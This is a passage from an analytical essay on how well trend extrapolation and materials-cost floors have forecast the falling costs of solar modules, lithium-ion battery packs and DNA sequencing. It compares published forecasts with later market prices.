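- The share of production that passed inspection rose from 75 to 95 percent, a factor of 1.27.

The price of purified silicon also fell, from $126 to $26 a kilogram. Most of that price pays for purification, since unpurified silicon costs about $2 a kilogram. At that price, the 86 grams of silicon in each watt of a 1980 panel would have cost 17 cents instead of $10.88. A materials floor therefore depends heavily on which stage of the supply chain the forecaster prices. A floor based on purified silicon includes another industry's processing costs, which can also fall.

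### What made modules cheaper

Kavlak and colleagues also estimate how much each change contributed to the fall in cost. This is hard because their effects multiply. For example, thinner wafers save less money per watt once efficiency has risen, so the saving attributed to each change depends on the order in which one counts them.

Kavlak and colleagues solve this by weighting each change by an average of the costs it acted on. For each part of the cost, the average is the difference between its values at the start and end of the period, divided by the difference between the logarithms of those values. Between 1980 and 2001, this gives $3.48 a watt for silicon, $3.91 for other materials and $4.94 for factory costs, or $12.33 in total. Higher efficiency reduces all three costs per watt because the same module produces more watts. Efficiency rose from 8 to 13 percent, and the logarithm of 13/8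 is 0.486. Multiplying this by $12.33 gives a saving of about $5.99 a watt, close to the $5.96 they report from unrounded figures.

| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per area of wafer | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
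| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer rejects | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

The contribution of each cause to the fall in module costs changed a lot over time. A typical factory made 1 megawatt of modules a year in 1980, 13 megawatts by 2001 and 1,000 by 2012, which is why larger factories became the biggest single cause after 2001. Kavlak and colleagues attribute most of the decline over the whole period to research and development, with economies of scale contributing nearly as much in the later years.

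*Modeling Photovoltaics Innovation and Deployment Dynamics* (Trancik, 2020) counts 85 separate innovations behind the falling cost of solar modules and the rest of the system, and notes how much solar gained from other technologies that were advancing at the same time. A forecaster in 1980 could hardly have listed these innovations in advance, but didn't need to know them to extend the cost trend.

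### A materials floor for a present module

The next table gives a cost floor for a current design, a 620-watt module of 2.7 square metres with glass on both sides. The quantities and prices are assumed round numbers, and the silicon quantity includes silicon lost in sawing.

| Material | Quantity | Price | Cost | Cents per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purified silicon | 1.3 kg | $6 per kg | $7.80 | 1.3 |
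| Silver | 6 g | $2 per g | $12.00 | 1.9 |
| Glass | 27 kg | $0.30 per kg | $8.10 | 1.3 |
| Aluminium | 2.5 kg | $3 per kg | $7.50 | 1.2 |
| Total | | | $35.40 | 5.7 |

Copper and plastics would add a little. Silver is the largest cost even though the module contains only 6 grams of it. Each $1 increase in the price per gram adds about 1 cent per watt.

If the same module had the wafers and efficiency of 2012, it would need 2.35 kilograms of silicon instead of 1.3 and would produce only 410 watts. If it also used twice as much silver, its floor would be 13.1 cents a watt at the same material prices. A standard Chinese module sold for 10.75 cents a watt at the end of September 2026, according to *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026), a report by the metals-market data company SMM. So without thinner wafers, less silver and higher efficiency, today's price would not cover the cost of the materials.

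Of these, efficiency has the largest effect, because it spreads the cost of the glass, the frame and everything else over more watts. It is also the one with a known physical limit, since a plain silicon cell can convert at most about 29 percent of sunlight. The module in the table is already at 23 percent, so makers would have to stack a second material on top of the silicon to go much further.

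The price is about 1.9 times this floor, so modules can become at most 47 percent cheaper if the design and the material prices stay the same. Treating that as the limit for 2040 would repeat the mistake of 1980, since makers could thin the wafers further or replace the silver with copper.

### Bottom-up estimates

At the beginning of 2012, silicon modules sold for $1.02 to $1.24 a watt in the most competitive markets, according to IRENA's *Cost Analysis of Solar Photovoltaics*. That year Powell and co-authors used a bottom-up model, which counts factories and labour as well as materials, to work out what it would take to make modules for $0.50 to $0.75 a watt, an ambitious range at about half the market price.

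Six years later the industry was well below that assumed minimum. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory calculates a "minimum sustainable price", which covers all of a maker's costs plus a normal profit. Woodhouse, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Crystalline Silicon Photovoltaic Module Manufacturing Costs and Sustainable Pricing*, put this price at $0.37 a watt for modules made in urban China in early 2018. The finished cells came to $0.21, assembling them into a module added $0.14, and the profit was $0.02. The same calculation had given $1.55 for 2010.

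Woodhouse and colleagues expected that thinner wafers, less silver and better cells would allow a sustainable price of $0.28 around 2020. For 2030 to 2040 they expected $0.24, assuming that makers would by then have learned to produce wafers without sawing them.

The Chinese export price is now less than half of that long-term figure, four years before the period it was meant for, and manufacturers still cut wafers with saws. The figure was too high partly because Woodhouse and colleagues left out economies of scale after early 2018. Their road map included only technical improvements that engineers could already see coming.

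### How much of today's price is below cost

One could defend the laboratory's estimate by arguing that Chinese makers built too many factories and are now selling at a loss, so the current price is a poor guide to what a module costs to make.

IRENA's *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025* describes an industry with thin margins and prices close to production cost. Touriño Jacobo (2026) reports in *PV Chart of the Week* that Chinese makers were struggling financially in November 2026. SMM found that when material costs rose in the summer of 2026, makers asked for higher prices and buyers mostly refused to pay them.

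Two earlier gluts suggest how large the losses might be. Reichelstein and Sahoo (2015), in *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules*, used the published accounts of ten large makers to estimate the price that would cover all their costs, including new factories. At the end of 2012 that price was $1.19 a watt, while modules sold for about $0.80, or 33 percent less. In 2018 modules sold for $0.20 to $0.40 a watt, and the middle of that range is 19 percent below the laboratory's $0.37.

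If today's price of 10.75 cents a watt is also 19 percent below full cost, a module costs 13.3 cents a watt to make and the maker loses 2.5 cents. If the gap is as large as in 2012, the cost is 16 cents and the loss is a little over 5. IRENA's description suggests that the true loss is closer to 2.5 cents, or lower still. Even 16 cents is well under the laboratory's 24 cents, and inflation since 2018 makes the difference larger. If modules really cost 24 cents a watt to make today, makers would be losing about 13 cents a watt, which is more than they sell them for.

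Makers can sell below full cost for years because they have already paid for their factories. Reichelstein and Sahoo found that even 2012 prices covered the costs that a maker could have avoided by shutting down. That episode ended mainly because costs fell to match prices. By 2018 the laboratory's full-cost price was less than half of the $0.80 that had looked unsustainably low in 2012.

Buyers in some countries pay more than these prices. *Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026) lists modules in September 2026 at $0.11 a watt in China, $0.14 to $0.25 in India and $0.30 in the United States. An American developer pays nearly three times the Chinese price, so a forecast of module prices has to name the country.

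### Forecasts from the trend

In 2010 *Nature* published a forecast of 2020 solar costs by Ferguson, Marburger, Farmer and Makhijani, using the simple form of Wright's law. Way and colleagues report that it was far more accurate than any projection made at the time with integrated assessment models or by the International Energy Agency. Farmer is an author of both papers, and a single success might be luck. The method's backtest on more than 50 technologies is stronger evidence.

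Trend forecasts for solar have also been wrong, usually because they were too cautious. For decades, module prices followed a 20 percent learning rate. Reichelstein and Sahoo estimated in 2015 that manufacturers' production costs, excluding equipment, were falling faster, by 26 percent per doubling. They projected a sustainable price of $0.70 for 2017 and $0.61 for 2020, which they described as well above the US government's target of $0.50. The laboratory's figure for early 2018 was $0.37, making the forecast nearly twice too high. They had conservatively assumed that the world would keep installing about 40 gigawatts a year, but it installed nearly 100 in 2017.

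Since 2020, extrapolating the trend has overestimated how fast costs would fall. A continued 15 percent annual decline from 2020 would have given a system cost of about $460 per kilowatt in 2024, in 2020 dollars. The actual cost was about $575, a decline of 10 percent a year. That is slower than in the 2010s but still much faster than in any of the 2,905 projections for that decade.

Modules now make up only about a sixth of a system's cost, so even if they were free, system costs would not fall at their earlier rate for long. Electricity from new solar plants cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2024, according to IRENA, and $44 in 2025, according to Dardour and Zamora (2026). IRENA expects rising component prices to push up the cost of new plants in 2026. It then expects costs to fall through 2035, but far more slowly than before.

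## Lithium-ion batteries: a materials floor for one chemistry

Few of the modellers who set cost floors for solar explained where their numbers came from. Hsieh and colleagues derived a floor for batteries from the metals in them and used it in a forecast with a date, which makes their work a much better test of the method. In 2019 they concluded that the leading type of electric-car battery was unlikely to fall to $100 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage, the price at which they thought electric cars could compete with petrol cars.

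A battery pack is a set of cells plus wiring, cooling and electronics. Each cell has two electrodes, a cathode and an anode, which contain the powders that store charge, called active materials. The cathode of an NMC cell contains lithium, nickel, manganese and cobalt. In a lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cell, iron and phosphate replace the nickel, manganese and cobalt. Per kilogram, LFP is cheaper but holds less energy.

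### A floor under a floor

Hsieh and colleagues split the price of an NMC pack into the minerals, the work of turning minerals into active materials, and everything else that goes into the pack. They then used two experience curves:

A(t) = (A₀ − M₀) · (x/x₀)^(−b₁) + M(t)

P(t) = (P₀ − A₀) · (y/y₀)^(−b₂) + A(t)

M is the cost of the minerals, A the cost of the finished active materials and P the price of the pack, all per kWh. Cumulative production is x for active materials and y for packs, and a subscript 0 marks the starting value. As in the solar models, experience reduces only the part of a cost above its floor. The floor for A is M, and the floor for P is A.

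The learning curves were fitted to 46 estimates of NMC pack prices from 2010 to 2016. The cost of making active materials fell by 3.5 percent per doubling of cumulative production, a slow rate because the process was already mature. The cost of making packs fell by 16.5 percent per doubling, plus or minus 4.5 percentage points.

For 2030 the model gave a pack price of $124 per kWh in 2017 dollars. It also gave $143 for 2025.

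| Cost per kWh, 2017 dollars | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | $31 | $40 |
| Making active materials | $28 | $26 |
| Making the pack | $84 | $58 |
| Pack price | $143 | $124 |

The 2030 column comes from the published percentages. The production forecast implies about two doublings between 2025 and 2030, and running the learning rates backwards over those doublings gives the 2025 split. Pack-making gets 30 percent cheaper in five years, but the whole pack gets only 13 percent cheaper because the minerals become more expensive.

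An ordinary experience curve, with no floor, gave a price of $77 for 2030. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expected $73 at the time. Active materials made up only 12 percent of the pack price in 2015, so curves with and without a floor fitted past prices about equally well.

### Comparing the forecasts with market prices

BloombergNEF published its latest annual battery price survey on 1 December 2026. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, reports average prices of $117 per kilowatt-hour for all packs and $104 for electric-car packs. The prices for LFP and for electric-car cells come from Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). The latest published NMC average is a year older and comes from BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). The conversion to 2017 dollars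 assumes that US consumer prices rose 31 percent from 2017 to 2025 and 35 percent from 2017 to 2026.

| Product | Price per kWh | In 2017 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| NMC pack, 2025 | $128 | $98 |
| Average pack, 2026 | $117 | $87 |
| Electric-car pack, 2026 | $104 | $77 |
| LFP pack, 2026 | $88 | $65 |
| Electric-car cell, 2026 | $78 | $58 |
| LFP cell, 2026 | $58 | $43 |

The fairest comparison is between forecast and actual prices for NMC packs in 2025. Hsieh and colleagues forecast $143 and the packs sold for $98, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 1.46. Their ordinary curve, which had no floor, must have passed through roughly $110 in 2025 to reach $77 in 2030, so its 2025 price was too high by a factor of only 1.13. They also discuss a less accurate curve without a floor, by Schmidt and co-authors, which put the price at about $150 once cumulative production reached a terawatt-hour,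 a point they expected the industry to reach by 2025.

It is not yet clear which forecast for 2030 will be closer. Measured as a ratio, the 2025 price of NMC packs, $98, is almost exactly halfway between the forecasts of $124 and $77, a factor of about 1.27 from each. If the packs get any cheaper in real terms by 2030, the ordinary curve will have been closer. Their price would have to fall by 4.7 percent a year from 2025 to reach the $77 that curve predicts.

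The $98 NMC figure could bias this comparison in either direction. It covers every use, including buses and commercial vehicles, whose packs sold for $207 outside China in 2026. NMC packs for cars therefore probably sell for less than $98, which would make the error in the forecast with the floor larger. But BloombergNEF describes overcapacity and "cut-throat competition" in 2025, so some makers may have been selling below cost. If the price was 20 percent below full cost, the cost was $122, and the $143 forecast was still 17 percent too high.

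The physical floor itself has held for NMC. The floor for 2030 was $66, which covers the cost of the minerals and of processing them into active materials, and NMC packs still sell for about one and a half times that. A complete LFP pack costs $65, slightly less than the NMC floor.

### Cobalt at $211 a kilogram

The forecast with the floor also relied on trend extrapolation, in this case of metal prices. Cobalt rose from $25 a kilogram in early 2016 to more than $90 in March 2018. Hsieh and colleagues left out the surges they attributed to political events and extended the rest in a straight line, adding $13.30 a kilogram each year. They called this a moderate increase, but over 14 years it takes cobalt to about $211 a kilogram. Their high case adds $27.30 a year, which takes cobalt to about $407 and the pack price to $140.

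A straight line is a poor model for the price of a commodity. Coal prices, for example, show no long-term trend over 150 years in Farmer and Lafond's data. A high cobalt price also gives battery makers a reason to use less cobalt, which they had already started to do. The digits in a cathode name like NMC811 give the proportions of nickel, manganese and cobalt, so cobalt makes up a third of the three metals in NMC111 and a tenth in NMC811. The older NMC111 uses roughly 0.39 kg of cobalt per kWh, and the newer NMC811 uses roughly 0.09 kg. At $211 a kilogram, the cobalt would cost $82 per kWh in NMC111 and $19 in NMC811.

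They foresaw this change. Their model selects the cheapest NMC recipe each year and moves to NMC811 around 2022, but it could not choose a chemistry other than NMC.

The next table gives a recomputed mineral floor for NMC811, using typical round figures for the quantities and assumed prices for nickel and cobalt. Lithium carbonate, the form in which much of the lithium is traded, recently cost about 80,000 yuan a tonne, according to *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At 7 yuan to the dollar, that is about $11.40 a kilogram.

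| Mineral | Kg per kWh | Price per kg | Cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | 0.70 | $16.00 | $11.20 |
| Lithium carbonate | 0.60 | $11.40 | $6.84 |
| Cobalt | 0.09 | $55.00 | $4.95 |
| Total | | | $22.99 |

The total is $17 in 2017 dollars, compared with $40 in the original forecast for 2030. Doubling the assumed cobalt price would add only $5, so an error in that price would matter little. Adding the $26 for making active materials gives a floor of $43, rather than the $66 implied by the original $40. That $26 covers processing done by another industry, as the price of purified silicon did for solar panels, so it isn't a hard limit either.

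With the new floor, the same model gives $101 for 2030. This is close to the low case of $93 that Hsieh and colleagues got by holding mineral prices at their 2016 level, which they considered quite unlikely.

Correcting the metal prices lowers the 2025 forecast from $143 to about $129, which removes only $14 of its $45 error. The other $31, about two-thirds of the error, must come from the cost of making active materials and packs, including the makers' profits. Either manufacturing got cheaper faster than the two learning rates implied, or the world produced more batteries than the forecast assumed, or margins shrank.

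The floor was useful for rejecting the lowest forecasts. When Hsieh and colleagues put their own production figures into two published models, the models gave 2030 NMC pack prices of $46 and $33. They objected that both were below the cost of the active materials. The recomputed floor of $43 still rules out $33, and a price of $46 would leave only $3 for manufacturing. NMC pack prices would have to fall 14 percent a year from their 2025 level to reach $46, and 20 percent a year to reach $33.

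### The switch to lithium iron phosphate

An LFP cell needs about as much lithium as an NMC cell, but its other minerals are cheap. With lithium carbonate at $11.40 a kilogram, and iron and phosphate adding a dollar or two per kWh, its mineral floor is around $8 per kWh in today's money, about a third of the figure for NMC811. LFP packs also sell for less, averaging $81 per kWh in 2025, 37 percent less than NMC packs.

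Hsieh and colleagues wrote that lowering the floor would require a new chemistry, and in that sense the switch to LFP supports them. But LFP, the chemistry that undercut their floor, was already in production, and they expected the industry to move away from it. Chinese carmakers were then replacing LFP with NMC to give their cars more range, and the forecast assumed that they would continue. Hsieh and colleagues also compared 24 combinations of battery chemicals for use in cars and singled out lithium-sulfur for its low cost, at $14 per kWh for the chemicals, although it lost capacity quickly.

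LFP's ingredients were known to be cheap, but forecasters didn't expect it to win, partly because a lower materials floor doesn't guarantee a lower price. *Battery cost forecasting* (Mauler, Duffner and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2014 bottom-up study by Patry and co-authors, which found that LFP cells cost more per kWh than their rivals despite the cheaper cathode. LFP cells store less energy, so the cost of their foils, casing and factory time is spread over fewer kilowatt-hours.

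Sodium-ion cells are in that position today. They replace the lithium with cheap sodium, but Joule Post gives their first surveyed price in China as $80 per kWh, while LFP cells average $58. A comparison of mineral costs doesn't account for their makers having far less production experience.

A forecaster in 2019 could have computed a materials floor for each chemistry on sale and used the lowest, which would have allowed for LFP without predicting its success. Beuse and co-authors did something close to this in 2020, in a model that Mauler and colleagues also describe. They added materials floors to an experience curve for lithium-ion batteries in general and got 2030 pack prices of $110 with average metal prices and $157 with high ones. They then found that the chemistry that would best protect buyers from high metal prices was LFP or a close relative containing manganese, at $107. They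 chose the right chemistry but overestimated its price, as LFP packs now cost about $68 in 2020 dollars.

### The same test on older batteries

*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, by Ziegler, Song and Trancik, contains the figures needed to check whether later cells cost less than the materials in earlier ones, a test like the one on solar modules. The study covers small cylindrical cells designed for high energy density and compares their costs in the late 1990s and early 2010s, in 2018 dollars.

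In the earlier period, a cell cost about $810 per kWh to make, of which materials and bought-in parts made up 75 percent, or roughly $610. By the early 2010s the whole cell cost about $210, a third of the supposed $610 minimum and less than the $235 that the cathode material alone had cost in the 1990s. The early data are sparse, and cells at the time sold for far more than $810, but only a very large error would reverse the result.

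Cathode cost fell by a factor of 3.3, from $235 to $71 per kWh, because the active powder became less expensive and each kWh required less of it. The powder's price fell from $87 to $40 a kilogram, a factor of 2.2. Each kilogram also held more charge, 180 ampere-hours instead of 139, and cells used 95 percent of that capacity instead of 84 percent. Together these two changes cut the quantity of powder per kWh by a factor of 1.47. Factories also wasted slightly less powder. A forecaster who tracked only the price and assumed a fixed quantity would have expected a cathode cost of $108 per kWh.

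Higher charge density, meaning more charge in a cell of the same size, was the largest single cause of the fall in the cost of the whole cell, accounting for 38 percent of it. Cheaper cathode materials accounted for 18 percent, lower non-material costs, such as labour and equipment, for 14 percent, and better use of the available charge for 9.5 percent. Higher charge density lowers the cost per kWh of everything in the cell, including the steel can, much as higher efficiency did for solar modules.

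Ziegler and co-authors attribute most of the decline to research and development, and most of that to chemistry and materials science. Economies of scale contributed less. Their data end in 2015 and omit LFP prices from the later period, so their results are weak evidence about the past decade. But they suggest that a forecaster who holds a battery's chemistry fixed leaves out the main way batteries have become cheaper.

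### How other methods did

A 2016 analysis by Ciez and Whitacre at Carnegie Mellon University made the same kind of mistake with a different method. They used a bottom-up model to vary the size, shape, chemistry and production volume of cells, and no version reached the US Department of Energy's target of $125 per kWh. They found that factories were already big enough to have most of the available economies of scale. The university quotes Ciez as saying that many of the materials were "already highly commoditized, and unlikely to see significant cost reductions".

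Ciez added that very cheap batteries might still be possible, but that the analysis showed no clear path to them. Ten years later, the average electric-car cell costs $78, not adjusted for inflation. Like the solar road map of Woodhouse and colleagues, the model included only improvements engineers could already describe.

Mauler and colleagues searched more than 2,000 publications and found 53 with original forecasts for lithium-based batteries. They sort them into four methods:

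- Learning curves sometimes track patents as well as production. Nykvist and co-authors used one in 2019 to forecast $43 to $119 for 2030.
- Literature-based projections combine earlier forecasts. Weiss and co-authors reported in 2012 that analysts expected about €100 by 2030.
- Expert elicitations collect estimates from specialists. Those interviewed by Catenacci and co-authors in 2013 expected $200 to $750 for 2030, and those interviewed by Few and co-authors in 2018 expected $20 to $511.
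- Bottom-up models often give no date, so they show what a design would cost but not when.

The average pack already costs less than any of the 2013 experts expected it to cost in 2030. The 2018 range includes today's price, but it is wide enough to include almost any price.

One of the learning curves allows a second test on NMC packs. In 2020, Penisa and co-authors used production and patents to forecast a 2025 price of $92. If they meant 2020 dollars, the actual price was about $103, so the forecast was 11 percent too low. The comparison with Hsieh and colleagues is a little unfair, because Penisa and co-authors had four more years of price data. But they also modeled rising lithium and cobalt prices, and found that learning and innovation outweighed the effect of the metals.

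Taken together, the 53 studies forecast too slow a fall in cost. Mauler and colleagues combined 360 data points from the studies into a single path, which reaches about $70 per kWh in 2050. Packs for stationary storage, the large batteries that support electricity grids, sold for $70 per kWh in 2025.

### When metal prices raised battery prices

In the years since BloombergNEF's series begins in 2010, the average pack price has risen twice, in 2022 and 2026. Materials mattered both times.

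The 2022 rise fits the argument for a floor well. Its biggest cause was higher prices for raw materials and components, according to BloombergNEF's lead author in Energy-Storage.News' *Lithium battery pack prices go up for first time*. Cells had traditionally made up about 70 percent of the cost of a car's battery pack, but by then they made up 83 percent. As the rest of the pack gets cheaper, its price depends more on what goes into the cells. The two-stage model predicts this dependence, which an ordinary experience curve cannot represent.

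The shock didn't last. At the end of 2021, BloombergNEF expected an average pack price of $135 for 2022 and less than $100 by 2024, Energy-Storage.News reported. The average was still $139 in 2023 but fell to $115 in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). In 2021 dollars, $115 is about $100, so the forecast was nearly right for 2024 after being badly wrong for 2022 and 2023.

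In 2025 metal prices rose again, partly because the Democratic Republic of Congo limited cobalt exports, but pack prices fell by 8 percent. BloombergNEF attributes the fall to long-term contracts, hedging and the wider use of LFP. McKerracher writes in *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* that metal shocks directly affected battery prices when the industry relied on NMC, but that this link has since weakened.

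BloombergNEF expected pack prices to fall another 3 percent in 2026, to $105 per kilowatt-hour, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). The actual price was $117, or about $114 in 2025 dollars, so the one-year forecast was 8 percent too low. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) notes that packs are still 92 percent cheaper than in 2010 in real terms.

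Metals were only one of several causes this time. Chinese demand for grid storage exceeded expectations, and LFP cells ran short. China reduced its tax rebate on battery exports and introduced a consumption tax, and the United States imposed tariffs. In September, CATL and EVE Energy, two large Chinese makers, led a round of price increases for storage cells (Xiao 2026, *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes*).

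Lithium carbonate had peaked at about 210,000 yuan a tonne before it dropped to 80,000. At 0.6 kg per kWh, that difference comes to 78 yuan, or about $11, per kWh. The price of grid-storage packs rose by $17 in 2026, so lithium could explain much of the rise if buyers paid the peak price. But the price of electric-car packs, many of which use the same chemistry, rose by only $2. Carmakers may have had better contracts, but such a wide gap suggests that the shortage of storage cells mattered at least as much as the price of lithium.

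The regional figures support the same conclusion. Metals trade on a world market, but pack prices rose 16 percent in North America and fell 4 percent in Europe. Buyers now pay $145 per kWh in North America and $88 in China. The $57 difference is more than twice the cost of all the minerals in the NMC811 table.

Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's battery research, told Kothari that such disturbances typically don't change the price trend over five or ten years. Prices peaked in early 2026 and have fallen since. BloombergNEF expects a lower average price in 2027, although China will end its export rebate in January and raise the consumption tax from 2 to 4 percent in September.

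## DNA sequencing: a trend that changed speed

The cost of reading DNA broke from its long-term trend in 2008. It fell more than 900-fold in four years, but since 2015 it has fallen more slowly than it did before 2008.

A human genome is a sequence of about three billion bases, of which there are four types. Sequencing machines read short fragments of it, and software works out where each fragment belongs. The fragments overlap at random and the machines make errors, so a laboratory reads each position several times. Thirty-fold coverage means an average of 30 readings per base.

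In Sanger sequencing, the method the Human Genome Project used, a laboratory copies each DNA fragment many times in a separate reaction, mixing in a few colour-labelled bases that stop the copying. This produces copies of every length, each ending in one of these bases. A machine then pulls the copies through a thin tube. The shortest come out first, and the order of the colours gives the sequence.

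The massively parallel machines that took over around 2007 and 2008 hold millions of DNA fragments on one slide. A typical machine turns each fragment into a tiny cluster of copies, adds one labelled base to every cluster, photographs the slide, removes the labels and repeats the cycle. Each dose of chemicals and each set of photographs therefore covers millions of fragments. The early machines read only 75 to 150 bases at a time, compared with 500 to 600 for Sanger machines. These shorter reads made it harder to piece together a genome that nobody had sequenced before.

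### The institute's cost series

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funded from 2001 to 2022. Its figures include labour, chemicals, overhead, initial data processing, and the price of machines spread over three years. They exclude quality control, technology development, project management, and all later analysis, such as aligning the fragments and interpreting the result. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* notes that the figures are not adjusted for inflation.

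Few of the figures describe a genome that someone sequenced. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the institute multiplies the average cost of sequencing a million bases by the amount of sequence a genome should need. For October 2005 this gave $13.8 million. The dog genome, which is similar in size and was published that year, cost about $30 million, though costs were changing during the project.

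The table gives the yearly decline in cost for each period, calculated by fitting a least-squares line to the logarithm of the cost. The 2022 cost is the published cost per million bases multiplied by 90,000, for 30-fold coverage.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001 – Oct 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.15 million | 34% | 20 months |
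| Oct 2007 – Oct 2011 | $7.15 million | $7,743 | 79% | 5 months |
| Jan 2012 – Apr 2015 | $7,666 | $4,211 | 14% | 4.7 years |
| July 2015 – May 2022 | $1,363 | $540 | 16% | 4 years |

Between the last two periods, the cost fell by a factor of three in a single quarter, when centres began using Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a group of sequencing machines.

The break in 2008 looks sharper than it was, because the institute included the new machines only from January of that year. Laser Focus World's *Manufacturers race toward the $1000 genome* reports that scientists had already used one in 2007 to sequence James Watson's genome for $2 to $3 million. That was less than half the institute's figure at the time.

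The job also became easier, because since 2008 the series has assumed that the laboratory can compare its fragments with an existing human genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the $1,000 genome "is really the $1000 alignment". But the short reads required five times as much coverage, so from October 2007 to April 2008 the cost per genome fell only 5-fold, while the cost per base fell 26-fold.

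### Forecasts from the trend

A forecaster who fitted a line to the reports up to October 2006 would have found that the cost fell 36 percent a year and predicted a cost of about $697,000 for October 2012. The actual cost was $6,618, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 105. By comparison, the trend forecasts for solar panels and batteries in earlier sections were wrong by a factor of about two or less. Extending the same line to May 2022 would have given $9,200, which is too high by a factor of 17. The error shrank because costs after 2012 fell more slowly than the old trend.

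Forecasts made in October 2012 depend almost entirely on which years the forecaster used. The average cost in 2020 was about $650.

| Reports used | Fall per year | Forecast for 2020 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2001 – Oct 2007 | 34% | $240 | 2.7 times too low |
| Sept 2001 – Oct 2012 | 64% | $1.83 | 360 times too low |
| Oct 2007 – Oct 2012 | 74% | $0.16 | 4,100 times too low |
| Oct 2011 – Oct 2012 | 20% | $1,100 | 1.7 times too high |

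The forecast that used all the data, normally the safe choice, was less than $2 per genome. The best forecast used a single year of reports, which few statisticians would have recommended in advance. A forecaster who had noticed that the switch to new machines was complete might have had a reason to ignore the years when costs fell steeply.

Wright's law does better on the first of these tests. Up to October 2006, the institute's cost per genome fell by 37 percent with each doubling of its centres' cumulative output. Applying that learning rate to the 10.8 doublings that followed by October 2012 gives a cost of $69,900, which is too high by a factor of 11 rather than 105. Rob Carlson, who had charted sequencing costs for years, experimented with Wright's law in June 2008, during the steep fall (Carlson (2008), *"Learning Curves" and Genomics*).

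But this calculation uses the actual output, which nobody knew in 2006. The institute's sequencing budget also shrank from about $124 million in 2007 to $110 million in 2011, while cumulative output grew several hundredfold. Much of the growth in output therefore resulted from cheaper sequencing rather than causing it.

### The $1,000 genome and arguments from physical inputs

In February 2004 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced two funding programmes. NIH's *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing* (2004) aimed to reduce the cost of sequencing a genome to $100,000 in about five years, and NIH's *Revolutionary Genome Sequencing Technologies* (2004) aimed to reduce it to $1,000 in about ten.

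Both documents put the realistic lower limit for Sanger sequencing at perhaps $5 million per genome. This floor is specific to the Sanger design. NIH attributes the figure to researchers' expectations and shows no calculation, but it seems reasonable for the machines of the time. *Emerging technologies in DNA sequencing* (Metzker, 2005) put the cost of a draft genome at $12 million, at least half of it for instruments. If labour and chemicals had been free, a draft would therefore still have cost about $6 million.

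Even with a much cheaper machine, small supplies would have kept Sanger sequencing expensive. Roger McIntosh, an engineering executive who was trying to shrink the method onto a chip, told GEN (2005) that a $100,000 genome would require eliminating the usual consumables, because even one pipette tip per read adds up. Six-fold coverage takes about 22.5 million reads of 800 bases. At an assumed 1 cent per tip, the tips alone would cost $225,000.

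The Sanger floor was never really tested, since the last reported Sanger cost was $7.15 million, still above the floor. The new machines went below the floor in their first report, at $3.06 million. NIH had expected a new method to do so, but was wrong about which would go furthest. It hoped for a 100-fold cost reduction from machines that build up DNA step by step. For a 10,000-fold reduction, it looked mainly to nanopores, tiny holes used to identify bases as a strand passes through. The step-by-step machines cut the cost about 38,000-fold between April 2004 and May 2022.

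George Church, a Harvard geneticist, wrote in January 2006 that new methods could produce a $20,000 genome in as little as four years (Church (2006), *Genomes for All*). The next table compares that estimate and the NIH targets with the forecasts a fitted trend would have given on the same date.

| Source | For January of | Estimate or target | Trend forecast | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
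| NIH, 2004 | 2009 | $100,000 | $3.0 million | $233,000 |
| NIH, 2004 | 2014 | $1,000 | $308,000 | $4,008 |
| Church, 2006 | 2010 | $20,000 | $1.8 million | $46,774 |

All three figures were too low by a factor of two to four, while the trend forecasts were too high by a factor of 13 to 77. The people who knew the new machines had a good idea of how far the cost would fall and when.

I would still not count the NIH targets as forecasts. NIH chose $1,000 because a genome at that price would transform medicine, and then paid for research to reach it. Maria Anderson's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant* quotes Jeff Schloss, who directed the institute's technology development, as saying that "the science is ready", which is a judgement about feasibility. The programme's main goal, machines that could assemble a new genome from scratch, was also harder than what the cost series measures. On the institute's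 easier measure, the cost fell below $1,000 for good in February 2019, five years late.

Church came closest to arguing from physical inputs. He identified chemicals and equipment as the biggest expenses and wrote that miniaturisation had already cut the chemicals in each reaction a billionfold. But his laboratory's cost per finished base was only nine times lower than that of the best Sanger systems. Although each reaction was tiny, the chemicals still had to cover the whole slide.

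Solexa, the company whose method Illumina later sold, made a similar argument about density. According to Scientist Live, its clusters allowed up to 500 times as many reads in the same area as a rival's beads, and the company expected a long-term advantage if the cost of chemicals fell in proportion. Solexa (2005) said in October that it expected to be the first to offer a $100,000 genome. Drug Discovery News reported that the company planned a broad launch for autumn 2006, but the institute's figure did not drop below $100,000 until October 2009.

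None of these was a true floor forecast. No one appears to have added up the minimum cost of the chemicals, enzymes and camera time needed to sequence a genome and then given a date by which the price would approach it.

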